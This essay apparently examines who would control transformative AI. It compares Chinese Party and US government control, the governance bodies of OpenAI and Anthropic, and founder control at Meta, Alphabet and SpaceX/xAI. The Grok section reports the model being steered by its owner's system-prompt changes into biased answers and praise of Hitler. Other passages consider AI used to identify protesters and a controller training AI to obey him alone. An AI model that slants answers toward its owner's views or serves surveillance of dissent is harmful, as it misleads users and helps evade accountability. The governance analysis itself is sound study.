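**Zero-Covid.** For almost three years strict lockdowns kept deaths very low, and through 2021 the policy probably saved a great many lives. In the spring of 2022 officials confined some 25 million people in Shanghai for about two months. Protests spread across the country that November, and in December the government abruptly abandoned the policy while many old people were still unvaccinated. Outside researchers estimate that between one and two million people died in the next two months.

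The zero-COVID policy began with a real concern for lives, as well as for the Party's reputation. The Party ended it out of weakness, because the virus was spreading too fast to contain, local governments had run out of money, and people had lost patience. Supporters of the Party call the reversal proof that it listens. But AI could have replaced the expensive human enforcers and identified protesters before they gathered, in which case the lockdowns might have continued.

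**Poverty.** Nearly 800 million Chinese people have risen out of extreme poverty since 1978, by the World Bank's count. This is one of the largest improvements in human welfare in history. Before then, the Party had done much to keep people poor, and its policies caused a famine around 1960 that killed tens of millions. Much of the later progress came from letting farmers and businesses trade, which made the country stronger and the Party more secure.

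Self-interest does not explain everything the Party does. In the 2010s the state spent heavily on remote villages whose people had almost no political influence, which is evidence that it also acts on values. But it is unclear, and worrying, how the Party would treat people once AI did most of the work and it no longer needed a productive population.

**War.** China's last major war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. Since then it has fought deadly skirmishes, including one with India in 2020 that killed at least 24 soldiers, and it has pressed its claims in the South China Sea with coast guard ships. It has refused to rule out force against Taiwan. Until about 2000, China held back mostly because it was weak. It could now defeat several of its neighbors but has not tried, which suggests some real caution. Its restraint toward Taiwan is poor evidence of that caution, because an invasion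 might mean war with the United States.

When China first tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". It gave up little by promising this, because a first strike on either superpower would have been suicidal. But China also kept its arsenal small for decades after it could afford a bigger one, which weakness does not explain. Its leaders seem to have thought that a few weapons were enough to deter an attack. The Pentagon now estimates that China has more than 600 warheads and will have over 1,000 by 2030, so China's behavior over the next decade will be a better test of the policy than its behavior over the last six.

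### Would Party control be worse than American control?

The best argument that control by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than American control is that the Party's mistakes would be harder to correct, even if American leaders were no kinder than Chinese ones. In November 2026 American voters took Congress away from the president's party, while Chinese citizens have never been able to vote out the Communist Party. Cai Xia, who taught for years at the Party's school for senior officials, said in a recording leaked in 2020 that the Party had become a "political zombie", unable to correct itself under Xi, and the Party expelled her. If Xi also had AI that could find every critic, his errors might go uncorrected for as long as the AI lasted.

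Employees of American AI companies provide another check, since they can resign publicly, talk to reporters and take the government to court. A commenter in the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks whether anyone at a Chinese lab has ever quit in protest over safety or resisted military work. A lack of known cases would be only weak evidence that nobody objects, because speaking out is risky.

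Chinese officials deny that elections are what make a government accountable. *China: Democracy That Works*, a 2021 government white paper, argues that there is no true democracy if people are "awakened only to cast a vote but become dormant afterwards". Eric X. Li, a Shanghai investor trained in political science, argued in a 2013 talk, *A Tale of Two Political Systems*, that the Party is adaptable. He pointed out that the same party had collectivized the land, later opened the country to markets and then admitted businesspeople as members, and that its leaders had to prove themselves for decades in lower posts.

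Li is right that the Party has changed course dramatically, but the largest change came only after Mao died, and Li was speaking before Xi abolished the presidential term limit. A system that corrects itself when the leader changes will struggle to do so if one leader stays for life.

The Party's case is stronger for people outside China and the United States, who make up nearly four in five of the world's population and could not vote against either controller. Since 1979 the United States has invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the Iraq war alone led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. China has not invaded any country in that time. An Iraqi has good reason to find the American constitution less reassuring than Xi's statement to the Party Congress in 2022 that China would "never seek hegemony or engage in expansionism".

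But the United States did those things as the world's strongest power, and China has never been in that position. In Xinjiang and Tibet, where the Party is unquestionably the strongest, it has treated cultural minorities harshly. Foreigners under its control might have even less protection than Chinese citizens, whose anger the Party at least fears.

Another argument for the Party, made by a participant in the same discussion, is that it would share the wealth from AI more evenly because it keeps billionaires in check. The Ant case supports the claim about billionaires, but Xi's views on welfare don't support the claim about sharing wealth. He has warned against "welfarism" that rewards the lazy, and Chinese benefits for the rural elderly are very small. American policy may be no more generous, but it could change within an election or two if most voters lost their jobs.

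On balance, Party control looks worse than control by the US government, mainly because there would be no peaceful way to replace the controller. The difference is large for people inside China and smaller for everyone else, and it would shrink if checks on the American government kept weakening. This comparison assumes that both governments would get AI that obeyed them. Other commenters in the discussion doubt that Chinese labs are working hard enough to ensure this, though one cites a 2024 report by the consultancy Concordia AI that found Chinese researchers discussing even the risk of extinction.

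Another participant observes that the practical question is usually whether China gets a given capability three months or a year after the United States. Governments rarely have to choose outright between American and Chinese AI. Chip controls and better security at the labs can lengthen China's delay, but they cannot keep it from developing powerful AI if takeoff is slow. In that case, Washington will have to deal with whoever controls China's AI, whatever it thinks of them.

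## Companies bound to a mission: OpenAI and Anthropic

An American AI company can refuse its government more easily than a Chinese one can, so its own leaders might end up controlling transformative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier labs, both say their mission is to make AI benefit humanity, but they also depend on investors who expect a profit. To keep profit from always coming first, each lets a body with no duty to investors elect directors. In theory, such a body could cancel a profitable model or dismiss a chief executive who ignored the mission.

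Fried and Reiter (2026) call the people in these bodies "self-appointed mission guardians" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, because they choose their own successors and answer to nobody else. A foundation also controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but the foundation's mission rarely conflicts with what investors want. At an AI company, the mission might require giving up enormous profits. Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company with such a sharp built-in conflict, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

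When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades they settled disputes in private. Then in July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. In response, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The board had hurt Unilever's investors and caused the opposite of what it wanted. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board later did the same.

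### OpenAI from charity to company

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Explaining why, Altman later testified that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's directors were free to put the mission first. But its supporters, who had pledged $1 billion, gave roughly $130 million, far less than the lab needed to train competitive models. Musk, who contributed $38 million, stopped donating after he failed to win control of the lab in 2017.

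In March 2019 OpenAI's directors set up a company that could raise money from investors and put it under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The company warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

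Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without getting a seat on the board. On paper, the nonprofit's directors kept all their authority. But OpenAI now relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and its employees held stakes that would make many of them rich if the company kept growing.

### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023 and nobody replaced them, so six remained by November. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outsiders were policy researcher Helen Toner, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

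On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Microsoft heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

On Saturday investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. He came to the office for talks on Sunday, but they failed. The directors also approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, but he declined. Late on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, whom they had appointed on Friday and who had sided with Altman.

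Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who stayed.

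The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. If the controller is whoever prevails when people disagree, OpenAI's controller in 2023 was an alliance of Altman, the staff and Microsoft. The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had the chips and the rights to OpenAI's technology, so they could have resumed their work there within weeks. The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

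The directors were partly responsible for the failure because they had not won over the staff or Microsoft and never published their evidence. Their case for dismissing Altman may also have been weaker than it would be in a real safety emergency. Toner and McCauley testified in 2026 about concerns over Altman's truthfulness. But a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require it. Altman rejoined the board that month. A board that could show employees a dangerous model might keep their support.

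Fried and Reiter consider the outcome a defeat for the mission as the directors understood it. Altman returned in a stronger position, and several of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. In the restructuring that took effect that October, the company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and dropped the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft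 held 27 percent, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

The Foundation's power comes from special rights and not from its 26 percent:

- It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk standards.

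The third power, halting a release, is the most practical because the committee can use it without dismissing anyone. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. But halting a release may not stop OpenAI from using the model internally, which is how a company would turn a small lead into a large one.

The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter was also on the company's board, including Altman, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board.

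Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit company dismantled and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Ortutay reports that Brockman told the court his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

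The jurors answered only questions about the deadline, as The Decoder notes in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left open whether donors can sue when a nonprofit AI lab becomes a business. Until a court decides that, the two attorneys general are the main outsiders able to enforce OpenAI's mission. These elected state officials have protected the mission most effectively so far, by preserving the Foundation's control in 2025.

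### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

The founders of DeepMind, a London lab, tried to create a body to protect its mission after they had sold the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million and agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology. By most accounts, the board met only once. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. They wanted to turn DeepMind into a company without shareholders, a legal form that British charities use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI.

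Google refused, and in April 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff the talks were over. DeepMind had little to bargain with, since it had lost £477 million in 2019 and Google's parent company had written off £1.1 billion of its debts. Its founders could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the lab. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, in charge.

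Hassabis had expected scientists and global leaders to govern the lab that developed advanced AI, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which summarizes a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. Any such arrangement has to be in place before the founders sell control, because a buyer has no reason to give it back.

### Who elects whom at Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Two years later they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have reasons to balance profit against the public benefit when the consequences would reach far beyond the company.

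The trust at first elected one of Anthropic's five directors and was to elect a majority as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, as its designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It gained that right in February 2026.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the sale, describes five classes of stock.

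| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
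| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the general vote fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board and the trust fills the other four. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the sale and Google owned 13.4 percent, but neither can vote on general matters. Members of the public who bought Class A shares can vote, though Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

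The founders' single share gives them control without much ownership. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still have a say in how the share's 50.1 percent of the vote is cast. Issuing new stock does not dilute those votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the company that holds it for 90 days.

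The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the sale. Its four members are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They elect their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. They have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). None of the four made their career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

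Suppose the four directors elected by the trust wanted to stop a training run and Amodei, who is also a director, refused. They could outvote the other three and dismiss him as chief executive, and the founders could not use the general vote to remove them. But all four seats would have to be filled. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, one of them had been empty since May. That had left the trust without the majority it was entitled to for about five months. It had elected only three of the six directors, and Amodei could break a tie on most questions.

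The founders also have a way around the trust. Its power has no expiration date, but its designers wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The designers described this as a safeguard for investors, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Stein-Perlman objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not published the full terms. In October 2026, loops found that the trust's founding agreement was still secret.

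Mowshowitz reads the share filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Nearly the same alliance defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to resign, but at Anthropic it would have a legal procedure to use instead. If a change to the trust needs more than half of the general vote, the founders can also protect the trust from outside investors by voting together against the change. The founders therefore strongly influence whether the trust survives, though it could matter most after they are gone.

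Anthropic's contracts may restrict it more than its investors do. Zinner counts roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and data centers, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The share sale left the company with about $117 billion in new cash, so it could afford a short pause. A long pause would cut its income while it still owed these payments, whatever the trustees wanted.

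### When the mission costs money

Both companies have made safety promises that later became hard to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. People familiar with the team later told reporters that the team never received close to that share. Its two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

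Anthropic retreated in a similar way. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that in September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published a policy of matching its safeguards to its models' abilities. The company wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, when investors valued it at $380 billion, Anthropic replaced that commitment with nonbinding goals. The trustees did not publicly object. Anthropic reasoned that a company that stops alone gives the lead to less careful rivals. This may well be true, but it was equally true in 2023, when stopping would have cost Anthropic far less.

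Still, that same month Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, although it risked losing government business by doing so.

On November 30, 2026, ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay. He also said that the company would not generally release new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each one to research how to make AI more capable. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, so even a short delay is evidence that its leaders are willing to do more than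 the filing suggested.

The benefit to everyone else is much smaller than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped. Anthropic could lose its narrow lead over OpenAI while postponing dangerous capabilities by less than a week. Fried and Reiter predicted this problem in general terms, writing that companies without guardians will rush to take the opportunities that guarded companies give up.

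The delay is also weak evidence about the trust, because Amodei announced it himself and the trustees did not have to overrule anyone. A body set up to protect a company's mission can show that it works only when the people running the company disagree with it.

### Outside evaluators

Trustees and foundation directors need to know what is happening inside a lab, and they usually learn it from the managers they supervise. Outside evaluators could be another source. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

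OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR soon tested Anthropic's promise by publishing an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic let both criticisms stand but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster.

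The public therefore learned METR's conclusion but could not check it. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was plausible, since instructions for speeding up AI research would be dangerous in a race. But a company about to gain a decisive advantage could give the same reason for hiding the facts that outsiders most needed. The regulators that bank examiners work for can also order a bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only publish, or withdraw its staff and say why.

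### Would the guardians win?

Defenders of mission bodies can fairly argue that public confrontations are a poor measure of these bodies' value. A chief executive who knows that independent directors could dismiss him may drop a reckless plan before anyone hears of it. The structure also protects cautious managers. Shareholders angry about a six-week delay could replace an ordinary company's board, but not Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors can also put safety ahead of profit without breaching their legal duty to shareholders.

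Critics answer that employees and founders, like investors, want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note that calls employees paid in stock "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the social mission. Founders have staked their reputations and usually most of their wealth on the company. If guardians know that all these people will oppose them, they may never act, and outsiders could not tell whether they had been deterred or simply agreed with the company. Fan and Nguyen, writing in a Harvard law journal, propose that the law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. This would at least keep a company from abolishing its committee after a dispute, and it would apply to competitors too.

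The 2023 crisis supports the critics, although one failed dismissal by a badly prepared board cannot settle the question. OpenAI's employees won by threatening to leave, because the company was worthless without them. That threat would be much weaker if transformative AI did most of the research, since the work would go on even if they all left. This could help a board dismiss a reckless chief executive, but it could also help him ignore the staff and the board if he had already trained the AI to obey him. Neither Anthropic's trustees nor the OpenAI Foundation runs the training that determines whose orders a model follows.

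## Companies controlled by one founder: Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's founders

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which in February 2026 bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models. None of these companies has a body like the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors and shares power with its founders. If one of them gained a decisive advantage, one or two people could decide how to use it, even if the other investors disagreed.

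### How a small stake becomes a majority

All three companies have dual-class shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which founders and a few insiders hold, carry ten.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder keeps 100 Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public buys 900 Class A shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10 percent of the company but has 52.6 percent of the votes. Under this arrangement, a founder who holds all the Class B shares can outvote everyone else with slightly more than one-eleventh of the total shares. If the company then issues 1,000 Class C shares with no votes, perhaps to pay its staff, the founder's stake falls to 5 percent but their share of the votes stays at 52.6 percent.

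| Founder | Company | Share of the equity | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 48.4% | 82.3% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Larry Page | Alphabet | At least 3.2% | 27.4% |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet | At least 3.0% | 25.3% |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet follow from the April share counts in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) and Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*. The equity figures for Page and Brin leave out any nonvoting shares they own. Musk's estimated share of the votes comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and his economic stake comes from Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX*.

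Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his Class B shares, which would then become ordinary shares, and still have a majority of the votes at Meta. Page and Brin have a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company, only when they vote together. If they disagreed, the remaining shareholders, with 47 percent of the votes, would decide. Neither founder has run the company since 2019, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has less than 1 percent of the votes.

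Musk has the most complete control of the four. He is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer, chairman and main owner, so he can direct how xAI trains its models and who uses them. In early 2024 he wanted about 25 percent of the votes at Tesla, which he called "[e]nough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned" (*Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX*, 2026), but he accepted no such limit at SpaceX.

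### What boards, courts and investors can still do

Meta's board can dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could vote the directors out and have their successors reappoint him. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk, because only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him. According to Fortune (2026), the overseers of several pension funds protested that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote against himself to be removed. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, called the provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

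Other shareholders can vote, but mostly just to express an opinion. In May 2026 a proposal to change Meta's dual-class structure received 26.5 percent of the votes. Without Zuckerberg's shares it would have received 85.2 percent, according to *Meta AGM Results*. A similar proposal at Alphabet in June received 31 percent. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support would have been about 96 percent without the Class B shares, assuming that their holders all voted with the board.

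Investors can also sell their shares. By early August SpaceX's stock had fallen by roughly half from its peak, according to Fortune (2026), but Musk kept all his votes. A low share price makes it harder to raise money and to attract staff with stock. That is a serious problem while a company is still building data centers, but much less of one once AI does most of its work.

Courts have occasionally been a more effective check on founders. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, planned to issue nonvoting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth without losing control. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and in September 2017 the company dropped the plan days before he was due to testify.

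SpaceX's shareholders would struggle to bring such a case. The company is incorporated in Texas, and its bylaws send most disputes to arbitration or to a business court that opened in 2024. In TechCrunch's *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton said that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit." She added that Delaware's courts had until recently been increasingly scrutinizing companies with a controlling founder. Regulators and prosecutors can still sue, because the bylaws don't bind governments.

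### Starlink in Ukraine

Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk switched it on in Ukraine within hours, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on it.

In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive naval drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. SpaceX had already blocked Starlink within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast. When the Ukrainians discovered this, they asked Musk to activate coverage there, and he refused. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Fortune (2023). His biographer, Walter Isaacson, had written that Musk ordered coverage turned off during the attack, but withdrew that claim in September 2023.

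A second episode, near Kherson, is disputed. In July 2025 Reuters cited three people who said that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage there in September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the area. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units lost a system they used to aim, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error, and Musk had earlier written of similar claims, "We would never do such a thing," as 2LT recounts. Three sources are enough to take the report seriously, but they are anonymous, and the outage alone does not show who ordered it.

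Musk reportedly feared that Ukrainian gains would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, a fear some American officials shared, according to *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025). His refusal over Crimea may have been wise. But he made a decision about war that governments normally make, and Ukraine had nobody else to ask. He later said he would have activated Starlink if President Biden had ordered it, but no order came.

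The Senate Armed Services Committee began looking into the Crimean decision only a year afterward (Dennis and Tiron, 2023, *Elon Musk’s Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny*). By then the Pentagon had signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say. But Ukraine still depends on Musk's goodwill. In March 2025 he wrote that its "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and then promised never to do so. In February 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine cut off terminals that Russian troops were using.

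### Changes to Grok

In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt, the text xAI adds to every conversation to guide the model, included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change and started publishing its system prompts.

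Outsiders cannot tell whether Musk knew about either change, but he openly pushed for the next one. In June 2025 he called an answer from Grok about right-wing violence a "major fail" and said he was working on it. In early July xAI instructed the model to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologized, blamed a faulty update and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. *The New York Times* later put a set of political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

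Grok 4, which xAI released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. After users noticed, xAI told the model not to base its answers on Musk's views.

Around New Year 2026, X's users used Grok to make enormous numbers of sexualized images of real women, and some of children. X first restricted the feature to paying customers, then said in mid-January that it would block such edits of real people. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations. Governments got Musk to change the policy in about two weeks, much faster than any shareholder could have.

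Political bias is harder to police. Users noticed xAI's changes in 2025 mainly because they were clumsy. A model that reliably did what its controller intended would be much subtler, and could favor its owner's opinions a little in millions of conversations without ever praising Hitler, as Grok did. Publishing the system prompt would not reveal a bias the company had trained into the model.

### Zuckerberg's reversals

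Zuckerberg has changed his mind several times about what people may say on Facebook. In 2018 he defended leaving Holocaust denial on the site, but he banned it in 2020. Meta suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 and let him back two years later.

The largest reversal came on January 7, 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to the presidency, when Zuckerberg ended Meta's US fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. He described the election as a "cultural tipping point". The previous year, Trump had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg for life if he interfered in the election. When asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to such threats, Trump said he "probably" was.

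Meta already had an Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that it set up in 2020 to review its content decisions. In April 2025 the board criticized the company for announcing the changes "hastily". The board could overturn Meta's rulings on individual posts but could not restore the old policy. At the annual meeting that spring, a proposal concerning hate on Meta's platforms failed, although *Meta SEC Filing* (2026) calculates that more than 46 percent of independent shareholders' votes supported it.

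Zuckerberg also no longer releases all of Meta's best models openly. In July 2024 he argued in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would spread power more evenly and make AI safer. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without publishing the weights, although it said it hoped to open later versions.

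Each change is defensible, since a model that is safe to publish in 2024 may have a dangerous successor, and many people thought the old content rules had gone too far. Committees reverse themselves too, as Anthropic did when it weakened its promise to pause. But Zuckerberg's decisions on speech have tended to follow political pressure, so his present views are a poor guide to what he would do with transformative AI under a different president. He also can never recall the models that Meta published before 2026, whereas he can restore a content rule in a day.

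### Musk's bid to control OpenAI

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a company to raise more money, and began to argue over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and control of the board at the start. Emails made public through his later lawsuit show how his colleagues reacted.

On September 20 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Sam Altman that the plan offered Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he did not want such control, but his conduct in the negotiations had convinced them otherwise. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. They wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also told Altman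 that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so badly.

A week before his colleagues emailed him, Musk had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 members, or perhaps 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. His colleagues worried that nobody could make him keep that promise once he had control. He replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. In early 2018 he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and he left the board when the others refused.

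The emails are better evidence than what the two sides said in court years later, because the writers were not yet opponents in a lawsuit. They show that people who knew Musk well, and needed his money, still thought it too dangerous to give him control, though not that he would have abused it. Sutskever and Brockman's warning also applied to anyone else given that control, and six years later Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman.

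### One founder or a committee?

Meta's board defends the dual-class structure by arguing that it lets managers focus on the long term. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality and smart glasses division, accounted for 18 percent of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion, and ordinary shareholders might have shut it down years ago. The same freedom could help with safety. Zuckerberg or Musk could stop training a dangerous model and accept the losses, while a chief executive with impatient investors might be fired for doing so.

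A founder can also act quickly. Musk got Starlink working in Ukraine before most governments had decided what to send. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, spent five days in 2023 dismissing their chief executive, appointing two replacements and then reinstating him. A single founder is easy to hold responsible because he cannot blame a decision on his colleagues. The public also has years of evidence about his character.

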